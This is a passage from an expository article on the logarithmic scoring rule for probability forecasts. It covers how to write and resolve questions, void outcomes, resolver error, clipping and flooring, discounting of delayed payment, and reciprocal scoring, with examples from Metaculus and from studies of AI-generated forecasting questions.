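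McCutcheon uses additivity to argue against this demand. Suppose one forecaster gives 1/2 to an event whose true probability is 1/4, and another gives 1/4 to an independent event whose true probability is 1/2. Their expected Brier losses are equal, as neutrality requires. If each also gives the other's event its true probability, and they are scored on the four combinations of outcomes, the expected Brier losses are 0.063 and 0.078. The second forecaster now has a larger loss than the first, though neither has made a further error. The expected log losses stay at 0.131 and 0.144 nats, because a correct forecast of an independent event adds nothing to them.

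Friedman called a scoring rule "effective" if, for some measure of distance, reports nearer to the belief always have a better expected score. According to Bickel, Friedman proved that the quadratic and spherical scores are effective and conjectured that the log score is not, whatever the distance. The log score does fail when distance is the absolute difference between probabilities. For a belief of 0.9, a report of 0.99 is nearer than a report of 0.8, yet it lowers the expected score by 0.144 nats, compared with 0.037 for 0.8. Nau replied in 1985 that effectiveness only adds a kind of transitivity among distributions, which is hard to justify. Absolute difference may also be the wrong measure here, since a report of 0.99 gives the other outcome a tenth of its believed probability, while 0.8 gives it double.

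Machete proved that when two forecasts of a two-outcome event err by the same amount in opposite directions, the log score favours the one closer to one half and the spherical score favours the one further from it. Suppose the true probability is 0.8, and two honest but mistaken forecasters say 0.7 and 0.9. Their expected Brier losses are the same. Under the log score, the cautious forecaster loses 0.026 nats on average and the overconfident one 0.044, while under the spherical score the overconfident one loses less. This difference gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs, but it matters to someone choosing between forecasters who are both somewhat wrong.

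For rare events, the log score therefore penalises underestimates more than overestimates of the same size. If the true chance of a drought is 2%, a forecast of 1% lowers the expected score about twice as much as a forecast of 3%. Machete recommends the log score for drought, where too low a forecast might leave water companies unprepared, and the spherical score for extreme inflation, where too high a forecast might set off panic buying. The drought advice is more convincing, because panic is an effect of publishing the forecast, and an organisation can deal with that more directly than by rewarding overconfidence.

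### How the rules rank real forecasters

Bickel compared the three rules on five years of a midterm exam in decision analysis at Stanford University. The 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions, knowing that the log score would set their marks. Over the whole exam, the ranking by log score correlated at 0.991 with the quadratic ranking and 0.992 with the spherical one, so any of the three rules would have been adequate for a rough ranking of the students.

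The scores ranked students less consistently on single questions. On one question, replacing the log score with the quadratic score would have dropped a tenth of the students by a number of places equal to at least 21% of the class. On every question in every year, some students gave the right answer a higher probability than a classmate did but would have scored no better under the quadratic or spherical score. On the worst question, this would have involved 28% of the class under the quadratic score and 31% under the spherical. Bickel re-examined an older weather-forecasting experiment with 30 participants, in which one person would have risen 11 places under the quadratic score and 15 under the spherical.

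These figures show how often the rules disagree, but only someone who already accepts locality will take the log ranking as correct. The students also answered only under the log score, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have answered differently under another rule.

### When each score suits

The log score suits an organisation for which the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. If a late finish would cost $10 million, the fair price of full insurance is $100,000 at 1% and $10,000 at 0.1%, but a Brier score would give the forecaster almost no reason to find out which probability is right. The log score also suits questions that come in stages, and records that the organisation will use as evidence about which forecasters to trust.

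A bounded score such as the Brier score is better when one mistake must not dominate the total score, as when training beginners, running a contest with few questions, or scoring forecasts where a typing error or disputed outcome could cause a huge loss. The user then gives up additivity and, with three or more outcomes, locality. For yes-or-no questions with probabilities mostly between 10% and 90%, the choice makes little difference.

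## Writing the question, settling the outcome and calculating the score

Calculating the log score requires a report and an outcome. The outcome was given in the proofs, but an organisation has to define it when writing the question in January and then determine in July what happened. A mistake at either step can change which report has the best expected score.

### From a vague question to a usable one

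Suppose the first draft of a question is "Will the new warehouse be ready on time?" Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test named after the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitely whether the event happened. This draft fails because it does not define "ready" or "on time". The clairvoyant might see that on 30 June forklifts are at work downstairs, electricians are still busy upstairs, and a revised schedule gives the builders until 31 July, and still be unable to answer yes or no.

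A usable version would be: "Will the city building department issue a final occupancy certificate for the whole warehouse, dated between 15 January and 30 June 2027 inclusive?" The following rules would go with it:

- The finance director will read the answer from the department's public register on 15 July 2027. If the register is offline, the director will use the date on the signed certificate.
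- A temporary certificate, or one for part of the building, does not count.
- If the organisation cancels the project before the department issues the certificate, the answer is no.
- If neither the register nor the certificate has established the date by 31 August 2027, the question is void.

The fixed deadline keeps the question the same even if the builders agree a new schedule. The question includes a start date because forecasters need to know exactly which events count. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, told AI agents to include one in the questions they wrote for the same reason. The finance director decides the outcome because the project manager has an interest in it. Metaculus likewise doesn't let people who submit questions decide the outcome, and it normally rejects a question that its staff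 would need more than about 15 minutes to settle.

Unclear definitions can make a question hard to settle. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about food made from cultured animal products with a menu price below $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly sells" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and the bet needed an arbiter.

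Asking about a specific indicator of the event can avoid such disputes. Bosse and colleagues suggest replacing a question about war between China and Taiwan with one about whether either side fires more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, since "missile" is much easier to define than "war". Likewise, asking about the occupancy certificate avoids having to define "ready". But the indicator may not match the event. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched a missile, but the confirmation never came, so the official answer was no. A forecaster who expected a launch but doubted that it would be confirmed should have given a low probability, which would not have helped anyone who wanted to know how likely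 a launch was.

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks writers whether they want to forecast what a source will report or what will actually happen. If they want the latter, they should list fallback sources. The checklist also warns against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, such as when a losing presidential candidate will concede, because people speak vaguely under pressure.

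When a question lists more than two outcomes, exactly one must turn out to be true. "By 30 June", "in July" and "after July" leave out the possibility that the project never finishes, so the last should read "after July or never". "By the end of June" and "by the end of July" overlap, because a June finish makes both true. If the organisation wants both probabilities, it can ask two yes-or-no questions and score each separately. The forecaster's two answers, such as 0.7 and 0.9, then need not add up to 1.

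### Void questions

Metaculus does not score questions it voids. It calls a question "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question did not cover them. Voiding is fair to forecasters who read an unclear question in different but reasonable ways. However, a rule that voids a question in foreseeable circumstances also changes which forecast has the highest expected score.

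Suppose the forecaster gives the warehouse a 0.7 probability of finishing on time, 0.2 of finishing late and 0.1 of being cancelled. If cancellation counts as a no, the best report is 0.7. If cancellation voids the question, the report only matters in the other two cases, and the expected score is

0.7 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q).

The expected score is highest at q = 0.7/0.9 = 0.778, which is the probability of an on-time finish given that nobody cancels the project. Metaculus deliberately uses this effect to get conditional forecasts. It asks for the probability of one event if another happens, and annuls the question if the condition is not met. An organisation buying cover against delay probably wants cancellation to count as a no, and must say so in advance.

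The effect is worst when a question has no clear way to resolve as no. Suppose the organisation asks whether the builder will confirm that it finished by 30 June, and voids the question if the builder says nothing. A builder that finishes late has no reason to write, so every scored question resolves as yes. The forecaster then does best by reporting a probability of 1, whatever they believe about the warehouse.

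Void questions should also be left out of the average. Scoring them as 0 would give them the best possible log score, so a forecaster who expects a bad result would have a reason to argue that the question was flawed.

### Recording the report

The record should contain every probability in the report, the time with its time zone, the exact wording of the question, and the information the forecaster had. A report of 0.7 in January and one of 0.95 in late June on the same event are based on very different evidence, so comparing their scores is a poor way to tell who is the better forecaster. Metaculus timestamps every report and averages the scores over the life of the question. It also strongly discourages changes to the wording once forecasting has begun, because they can change the meaning of earlier reports.

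Saving the evidence also makes it possible to compare AI systems later. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents research each of their questions on the web between 21 and 27 October 2025, and saved the results. Google released Gemini 3 Pro near the end of the year, but the researchers could still test it fairly by giving it the October research and telling it that the date was in October. If the model had searched the web itself, it could have found some of the answers.

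### When the official answer is wrong

Suppose the person who settles the question gets it wrong with probability e, whichever answer is true. The forecaster earns ln q if the official answer is yes, and that can happen in two ways: the warehouse finishes on time and the official answer is right, or it finishes late and the official answer is wrong. The probability of an official yes is therefore

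p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

and this is the best report. With a belief of 0.99 and an error rate of 5%, it is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941.

Errors in the official answers pull the best report towards one half, and they matter most to confident forecasters. If 5% of official answers are wrong, the best report for a forecaster whose belief is 0.99 is 0.941, and reporting 0.99 instead lowers their expected score by 0.057 nats. If the belief is 0.7, the best report is 0.68, and reporting 0.7 lowers the expected score by only 0.001 nats. At this error rate, the best report is never above 0.95, however sure the forecaster is of the event.

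An organisation that doesn't know about this adjustment can make an expensive mistake. If a late finish would cost $10 million, a report of 0.941 suggests a fair insurance premium of $590,000, but the forecaster's actual belief of 0.99 implies $100,000. When the forecaster has adjusted for a known error rate, the organisation can recover the belief from the report:

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

This gives (0.941 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.99, which is the wrong belief if the forecaster never made the adjustment. The two sides therefore have to agree on which probability the report represents.

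The alternative is to correct the score and let the forecaster report their belief in the event itself. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted such a correction from machine learning, where researchers use it to train models on data with wrong labels. For an error rate of e in both directions, the corrected score after an official yes is

[(1 − e) ln q − e ln(1 − q)] / (1 − 2e),

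and the score after an official no swaps the two logarithms. For a report of 0.99 and an error rate of 5%, these come to +0.245 and −4.860. If the warehouse really did finish on time, the average is 0.95 × 0.245 − 0.05 × 4.860 = −0.010, which is exactly ln 0.99. The errors cancel out on average, so honesty about the event is again the best strategy.

The correction makes individual scores noisier. It divides the gap between the score for a yes and the score for a no by 1 − 2e, so the gap grows by about 11% with a 5% error rate and by 150% with a 30% error rate. At 50%, the official answers carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Liu and Chen also give a version for when wrong yeses and wrong noes occur at different rates. This case is more realistic, because a resolver who finds no evidence of an obscure event will tend to answer no. If the resolver misses 10% of the events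 that happen and never records one that didn't, a forecaster whose belief is 0.99 gets the best expected score under the ordinary log score by reporting 0.891.

Both remedies require the organisation to know the error rate, and both assume that the forecaster can't tell which answers will be wrong. If certificates from one district often reach the register late, a forecaster who knows this can gain by reporting lower probabilities for that district, even under the corrected score.

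### Measuring the error rate

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch measured how often questions and official answers are faulty when AI systems produce both. Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, their agents turned 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents checked the drafts and passed only those they rated "great" for both quality and clarity and "very certainly" possible for an AI system to resolve. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions.

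In January 2026, three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. The final count was 436 yes, 1,058 no and 5 void.

To check the results, an expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes on each. The expert judged that 3 of them should be void, one because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection and two because the permitted sources did not publish the data needed. The agents had resolved 4 of the 100 questions incorrectly, getting two yes-or-no answers backwards and answering two questions that should have been void.

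The headline figures of about 96% usable questions and about 95% correct resolutions come from these 3 void questions and 4 wrong resolutions. The raw rates are 97% and 96%, but Bosse and colleagues started from a uniform prior, which adds one success and one failure to each count and gives error rates of 4/102 = 3.9% and 5/102 = 4.9%. The 95% intervals are wide, at 1.1% to 8.4% for void questions and 1.6% to 9.8% for wrong resolutions. Bosse and colleagues compare their void rate favourably with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, but 8% lies inside their interval, so a sample of 100 is too small to show that their rate is lower. Other expert forecasters read 149 of the questions and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, about twice the share that turned out to be void.

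The 4.9% figure also differs from the e in the formula for the best report, because e counts only answers that are the wrong way round. The sample had two of these among its 97 valid questions, or about 2%. At that rate, the best report for a belief of 0.99 is 0.970 instead of 0.941.

The agents' mistakes followed a pattern. The Gemini agents never voided a question, and tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. They also struggled with events that the press would not have covered. For example, the agents gave the wrong answer on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, since finding no news of an addition doesn't show that there was none. Newer models may do better, but an organisation would have to check a sample by hand to find out.

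Agreement between resolvers is a poor substitute for that check. Liu and Chen show how to estimate reporters' unknown error rates from how often two or three of them agree, knowing only whether yes or no is the more common true answer. But their method requires the reporters' mistakes to be independent. Two of the three Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on 100 to 102. Copies of one model probably share many mistakes, which would count as agreement.

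### The score for each type of question

Once a question with two or more listed outcomes is settled, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the outcome that occurred.

A continuous quantity, such as the exact finishing time, needs a different formula because any exact value has probability zero. The forecaster reports a probability density, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that the outcome falls in that interval. The score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the value that occurred. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly over 20 days in June. The density is 1/20 = 0.05 per day, and if the warehouse finishes within those days, the score is ln 0.05 = −2.996.

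Density is probability per unit, so its value depends on the unit. The same forecast has a density of 0.35 per week, and ln 0.35 is −1.050. Changing from days to weeks adds ln 7 = 1.946 to every forecaster's score on that question. This doesn't change the best report or the gap between two forecasters, but it does affect comparisons between people who answered different questions. Waghmare and Ziegel define the score in all these cases as the log of a density relative to a reference measure. For categories the reference measure is a count of the outcomes, and for a date it is length in days, weeks or another unit.

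The table shows scores for five forecasts. The last column gives Metaculus's Baseline score, a rescaled log score. In the final row, this score is calculated as if the question allowed dates over a 100-day range.

| Question | Report | Outcome | Log score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time? | 0.7 yes | Yes | ln 0.7 = −0.357 | +49 |
| On time? | 0.9 yes | No | ln 0.1 = −2.303 | −232 |
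| By 30 June, in July, or later/never | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | July | ln 0.3 = −1.204 | −10 |
| Which of eight months? | 0.4 on June | June | ln 0.4 = −0.916 | +56 |
| Exact finishing date | Even over 20 days | Within the 20 days | ln 0.05 = −2.996 | +80 |

Raw log scores are not comparable across types of question. The forecast of the exact date was good, but it has the lowest log score, lower even than the badly wrong forecast of 0.9 in the second row.

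A density can also be greater than 1, so a continuous log score can be positive, and it has no upper limit. Forecasters can exploit this when the official answer is less precise than the forecast. If a Metaculus question about a date gives only the day, the official time is noon UTC. Without limits on the curve's shape, a forecaster could put a thin spike at noon on each day and get a very high score without knowing anything more about the date. Metaculus limits how sharp a curve can be. An organisation that records only the day can avoid the problem by asking for a probability for each day.

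Waghmare and Ziegel note that meteorologists mostly use the continuous ranked probability score for such quantities instead. It extends the ranked probability score by taking the forecast probability that the event happens by each possible date and adding up the Brier scores, which gives a result in days.

### Rescaling against a uniform forecast

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that users found it unintuitive for every score on a yes-or-no question to be negative. The Baseline score therefore measures how much better a report did than a uniform forecast, which gives every outcome the same probability. For a question with N outcomes, Metaculus calculates it as

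100 × [ln(probability given to the outcome) − ln(1/N)] / ln N.

A uniform forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Metaculus multiplies by 100 because most users who answered its survey preferred scores that go up to 100. On a yes-or-no question, a report of 0.8 scores +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no. A forecaster who believes the probability of yes is 0.8 has an expected score of +28 for reporting 0.8 and +21 for reporting 0.9.

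Within any one question, the Baseline score is the log score multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so honesty remains the best strategy. For continuous questions, subtracting the uniform forecast's log score also makes the result independent of units. In the last row of the table, the forecast has a density of 0.05 per day and the uniform forecast has 0.01. Both densities are seven times larger when measured per week, so their ratio is still 5. Metaculus chose the scale for these questions empirically, to make average scores roughly match those on yes-or-no questions. Its published worst score of −230, at a density one-hundredth of the uniform one, implies that it divides by about 2 instead of ln N.

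Because the divisor changes with the number of outcomes, Baseline scores do not add up as log scores do. One nat is worth 144 points on a yes-or-no question but 48 points on a question with eight outcomes. If an organisation splits the eight-month question into three yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining months, a perfect forecaster earns 300 points instead of 100. Rankings can also reverse, since a forecaster who is ahead by one nat on an eight-outcome question and behind by half a nat on a yes-or-no question leads in total log score but trails by 24 Baseline points. An organisation that uses the total to help decide whom to trust should keep the unscaled log scores as well.

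A positive Baseline score does not demonstrate skill, because the uniform forecast is often easy to beat. Anyone who gives a 1% chance to an event that hardly ever happens will usually score +99. Metaculus also publishes a Peer score, which compares forecasters with one another.

### Clipping

The usual way to avoid a score of minus infinity is to clip reports to a range. Metaculus accepts 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so the worst possible log score is ln 0.001 = −6.908, or −897 on the Baseline scale.

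Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting their true belief if it lies within the range. If it lies outside, they do best by reporting the nearest limit, because the expected score falls steadily as the report moves away from the belief. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.0001 and another who believes it is 0.000001 will both report 0.001, and the organisation can't tell them apart. Reporting 0.001 instead of 0.0001 loses the first forecaster only 0.0007 nats on average, but the gap between the two probabilities matters more to someone pricing insurance, since the fair premium at 0.001 is ten times the premium at 0.0001. The range should therefore extend beyond any probability that would change the decision.

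When there are many outcomes, raising the small probabilities means lowering the large ones enough to keep the total at 1. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 to the favourite among 64 teams and 0 to the rest. Clipping each probability separately to between 0.001 and 0.999 would leave 0.999 on the favourite and 0.001 on each of the other 63, a total of 1.062. The proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score fails if the total can exceed 1, so the entry form has to make the probabilities add up to 1 after clipping.

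For continuous questions, Metaculus adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast curve so that no value in the range has zero density. Forecasters should therefore want the adjusted curve to match their belief. This makes almost no difference unless the density they want is close to 0.01.

### Why flooring the score breaks honesty

A programmer can avoid the infinite penalty in a way that looks the same as clipping. The system accepts any report, including 0, but replaces a probability below 0.001 with 0.001 when it takes the logarithm, leaving the rest of the report unchanged. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET*, a paper on training language models to forecast, that the resulting score is not proper. They consider a belief below 0.001, for which an honest report and a report of 0 get the same penalty if the unlikely event happens, but the report of 0 scores slightly better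 if it does not.

The problem extends to beliefs above the floor. Suppose the forecaster believes that a late finish has probability 0.002. An honest report has an expected score of

0.002 ln 0.002 + 0.998 ln 0.998 = −0.0144.

A report of 0 for a late finish puts 1 on an on-time finish. It scores ln 1 = 0 if the warehouse is on time and ln 0.001 if it is late, so its expected score is

0.002 ln 0.001 = −0.0138.

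The forecaster gets a higher expected score by claiming to be certain. If the system had clipped the whole report, 0 and 1 would have become 0.001 and 0.999, and the expected score would have been −0.0148, lower than for an honest report.

To find where the temptation ends, write f for the floor and p for the belief in the unlikely outcome. Reporting 0 beats honesty when

p ln f > p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

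which rearranges to

p ln(p/f) < −(1 − p) ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the right-hand side is close to p. Dividing both sides by p gives ln(p/f) < 1, or p/f < e ≈ 2.718. A forecaster therefore gains by reporting 0 whenever their belief is below roughly 2.7 times the floor. With a floor of 0.001, they gain by reporting 0 for any belief below about 0.0027 and, by symmetry, 1 for any belief above about 0.9973. With a floor of 0.01, a forecaster who thinks there is a 2.5% chance of delay does best by reporting 0.

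With a floor of 0.001, a forecaster who gives an outcome a 0.002 chance on a yes-or-no question raises the expected score by only 0.0006 nats by reporting certainty that it won't happen. At $1,000 per nat, that is worth 61 cents. The gain is larger when a question has many unlikely outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives one supplier a 0.8 chance of winning a contract and 100 others 0.002 each. With the same floor, reporting certainty in the favourite raises the expected score by 0.040 nats, and the organisation doesn't learn that the forecaster sees a 20% chance of another supplier winning.

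## Handling the wait for the outcome

The organisation takes the forecaster's report in January and cannot score it until the summer. A five-month wait hardly affects the forecaster's incentives, but a five-year wait can change which report has the highest expected reward. Some questions take so long to settle that any payment has to come before anyone knows the answer.

### Payment on a fixed date

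Most people prefer a dollar now to a dollar later. The discount factor d is the value today of a dollar that arrives later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar that arrives in five years is worth 1/1.1⁵ = $0.62 today.

Suppose the organisation asks a five-year question and promises to pay on a fixed date five years from now, whatever happens. The delay multiplies every possible payment by the same discount factor d. Because d is positive, the honest report still gives the forecaster the highest expected value.

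The delay weakens the forecaster's motive to do research. In the earlier example, reading the project's accounts was worth $182 to the forecaster at $1,000 per nat. If the money arrives five years later, that gain is worth $113 today, so a forecaster who values an afternoon at $150 would not read the accounts. The organisation would have to pay about $1,610 per nat to restore the original incentive.

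Doubt about being paid has the same effect, provided it is equally strong for both outcomes. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of ways to reward reports that nobody can check, notes that a proper score stays proper when multiplied by a constant probability that anyone will evaluate the report. An organisation could therefore ask for the probability that each of ten scientific findings will replicate, then pay to replicate only one, chosen at random. If it pays the forecaster ten times as much per nat, the expected reward is the same as if it had replicated all ten.

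### When yes settles before no

Many long-running questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline. Such a question can resolve as yes on the day the event happens, but it can resolve as no only after the deadline passes. If the organisation pays as soon as the question resolves, a payment for a yes arrives earlier than the same payment for a no, so it is worth more today.

Write d₁ for the discount factor on the payment after a yes and d₀ for the one after a no. The forecaster values a report q at

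d₁p ln q + d₀(1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope is d₁p/q − d₀(1 − p)/(1 − q). It is positive for small q and negative for large q, and it equals zero at

q = d₁p / (d₁p + d₀(1 − p)).

The best report multiplies the odds of the forecaster's belief p by d₁/d₀, so it equals p only if d₁ = d₀ or the forecaster is certain.

For example, the organisation asks whether the city council will approve a rail link to the warehouse within five years. The forecaster believes the probability is 0.5 and expects any approval to come in one year. At a 10% discount rate, the discount factor is d₁ = 1/1.1 = 0.909 for a yes and d₀ = 1/1.1⁵ = 0.621 for a no, so the best report is 0.455/(0.455 + 0.310) = 0.594. Raising the report above 0.5 improves the score after a yes and worsens it after a no, but the improvement would come four years sooner.

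The table gives the best report for other beliefs and discount rates, again with a yes after one year and a no after five.

| Belief | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| 0.10 | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.187 |
| 0.50 | 0.549 | 0.594 | 0.675 |
| 0.90 | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.949 |

At $1,000 per nat, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5 gains only about $14 in today's money by reporting 0.594. But every impatient forecaster has a reason to err in the same direction, so averaging many reports would not remove the error. Adding a fixed sum to every payment doesn't remove it either. If the date of approval is uncertain, d₁ is the average discount factor over the possible dates.

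On short questions, the timing of payment has a negligible effect on which probability a forecaster should report. Suppose the organisation would pay the forecaster three months earlier if a warehouse is on time than if it is late. A forecaster who believes the chance of it being on time is 0.7, and who discounts at 10% a year, would do best to report 0.705.

The same formula applies when forecasters think their chance of being paid depends on the outcome, with d₁ and d₀ now standing for that chance. Lehmann's example is a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. A forecaster who expects no pay from a bankrupt firm has d₁ = 0, so the best report is 0 whatever they believe. If they expect a 30% chance of being paid after a bankruptcy and are sure of being paid otherwise, a belief of 0.1 becomes a report of 0.032. The firm could solve this by placing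 the money with a third party in advance. Lehmann points out that experts forecasting a global catastrophe have the same problem, but a third party would be little help to them because money may be worthless to them afterwards.

The simplest remedy for discounting is to pay on the deadline even when the question resolves early, which works for any discount rate. The organisation can still announce the score at once. Alternatively, it can pay on resolution and add interest to later payments, so that early and late payments have the same value today. This works only if the interest rate matches the forecaster's discount rate, which the organisation seldom knows. If it pays 5% interest and the forecaster discounts at 10%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5 still does best by reporting 0.546.

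### Revised forecasts and early closure

A forecaster who learns something in March should be able to revise January's report. The organisation can keep every dated report, score each one against the final outcome, and add up the scores using weights it chose in advance. Each report affects only its own term in the sum, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe on each date. Penalising revisions would give the forecaster a reason to keep later reports too close to the first one.

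Metaculus weights each report by how long it stood. In its worked example, a yes-or-no question stays open for five days and resolves as yes. A forecaster reports nothing on day 1, 40% on day 2 and 70% on day 3, makes no change on day 4, and moves to 80% on day 5. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

An honest forecaster never expects a Baseline score below 0, so the zero for day 1 gives them no reason to withhold a forecast. Raw log scores are never positive, so with them the same zero would reward not forecasting.

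Early resolution complicates the average. Suppose a question will stay open for ten months unless the event happens first. The forecaster gives the event a 0.5 probability and thinks that, if it happens at all, it will happen at the end of the second month. An obvious method is to average the scores over the months in which the question was open. The first month's report would then make up half of the average if the answer is yes and a tenth of it if the answer is no. These weights distort the report just as unequal discount factors do:

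q = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.833.

The forecaster would report 0.833 for two months and then drop close to zero if nothing had happened. Metaculus gives a similar example about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without a correction, forecasters could gain by reporting close to 100% at the start, when the question can only resolve as yes, and lower probabilities towards the end.

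Metaculus averages the score over the whole scheduled period and enters zeros for the time after an early resolution. On a ten-month question, each month's report then has a weight of one tenth whichever way the question resolves. Forecasters who were right often find the result disappointing. Someone who reported 80% for two months before the event happened gets 68 × 2/10, or about +14, instead of +68. The zeros lower the score, but they are needed to give forecasters an incentive to report honestly in the first month.

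If the organisation needs a forecast only for a decision in January, it can score the January report alone instead of averaging. Metaculus calls a score for the report in effect at one chosen moment a "spot" score.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open and several related sites is not proper. In some situations, forecasters with correct beliefs get a better expected score by entering a probability much higher than they believe, an effect Sempere and Lawsen describe as large.

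### Scoring against another forecast

Nobody will ever observe how many people would have died in 2020 under a policy the government did not adopt. For questions like this, or ones that will take decades to settle, the organisation can score the report against a reference forecast, made later or by other people, instead of the outcome.

Write r for the probability of yes in the reference forecast. The score for a report q is

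r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q).

This is the average log score the report would earn if the event happened with probability r. The forecaster does not yet know r, but the score is linear in r, so averaging over its possible values just replaces r with its expected value, m:

m ln q + (1 − m) ln(1 − q).

When a forecast q is scored against a reference probability that the forecaster expects to average m, the expected log score is the same as for a forecaster whose belief is m, so it is highest at q = m. Forecasters therefore do best to report the average value they expect the reference to take. This equals their belief only if they expect the reference to be unbiased, that is, to equal their current belief on average. A forecaster who believes 0.7 but expects the reference panel to give 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability should report 0.85.

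The reference is unbiased in this sense if the reference forecaster knows everything the original forecaster knows, and perhaps more, and updates correctly. A forecaster who could predict which way their belief would move should have moved it already. For example, the project's accounts would move a belief of 0.7 to 0.875 with probability 0.72 or to 0.25 with probability 0.28, and the average is still 0.7.

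The argument fails if the forecaster has evidence that the reference forecaster lacks. Suppose both start at 0.5, and each then sees a separate piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. The forecaster's evidence points to yes, so their belief is now 0.8. The reference forecaster's evidence will also point to yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In that case the reference will be 0.8, and otherwise 0.2, so its expected value is

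0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608.

The forecaster does best to report 0.608, and the organisation loses most of what they found out.

Showing the report to the reference forecaster would fix this, as long as the reference forecaster believes it. The reference would then be 0.941 if the two pieces of evidence agree and 0.5 if they conflict, which averages to 0.8. But the forecaster could then influence the reference. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives an example in which a forecaster's evidence can lead to a belief of either 0.49 or 0.99, while the reference forecaster has almost no evidence. A forecaster who believes 0.49 and says so expects a score of −0.693. If they claim 0.99 instead, the reference forecaster believes them and also says about 0.99, which raises the expected score to about −0.06. The log score is higher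 when two confident forecasts agree than when two uncertain ones do, so the forecaster can raise their expected score by making the reference forecaster falsely confident.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into separate teams, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Each person's prize falls with the squared distance between their forecast and that median. Under this rule, as under the log score, the best report is the expected value of the median. The method works if forecasters expect the other team to be about right on average.

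To show what could go wrong, Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They would answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Each of the three shared answers is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing their answer while the others keep theirs. The prize therefore gives them no reason to prefer the careful answer to 0.

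The proposed solution is to ensure that at least one forecaster, Anna, always does the work, and that the others know it. If everyone also expects careful research to lead to the same number, the only remaining equilibrium is 500 million. Karger and colleagues extend this to any number of forecasters, but the extension depends on a prize that requires every answer to match. The version they recommend rewards closeness to a team's median, which one careful person in a team of twelve can hardly move. Many members would have to be careful, and the other team would have to expect it.

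They also offer a model in which a forecaster who reports f gains

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here θ is the best possible forecast, f̄ is the average of the others' forecasts, and α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake. π is the size of the prize, which the organiser sets, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. A larger prize leads to more effort, which gives the forecaster a more precise estimate of θ. Because every forecaster's estimate is unbiased, each one's best guess of both θ and f̄ is their own estimate, so they report it. But the drop in the best report from 0.8 to 0.608 came from a shared starting estimate of 0.5, and forecasters in this model have no shared starting estimate.

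Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which forecasters might depart from honesty:

- They may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias. Recruiting people with good records makes this less likely.
- They may ignore information that the other team lacks, such as an untranslated article. Large teams that share what they find should reduce the problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the other team will miss it only 0.5% of the time.
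- They may be lazy. The organiser can require visible contributions to team discussions and have judges rate the reasoning.
- They may collude with a friend on the other team. The organiser can keep membership secret, use more than two teams, and monitor how people reach their forecasts.

The calculation about the article depends heavily on each person having a 10% chance of finding it. If the chance is 1%, the other team will miss it about 60% of the time. Reciprocal scoring therefore gives forecasters the least reason to reveal rare expertise, which is the information an organisation would most like to buy.

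In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about COVID-19 figures, weather and markets that would resolve at the end of the month. They randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. One group competed for accuracy prizes based on the outcomes. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier US government tournament. A control group entered a lottery for the same prizes, regardless of accuracy.

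On a standardised measure of squared error, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for participants competing on outcomes, −0.52 for those competing under reciprocal scoring, and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the two competing groups was well within chance, but the control group did significantly worse than either. Both competing groups also spent slightly longer on the survey than the control group.

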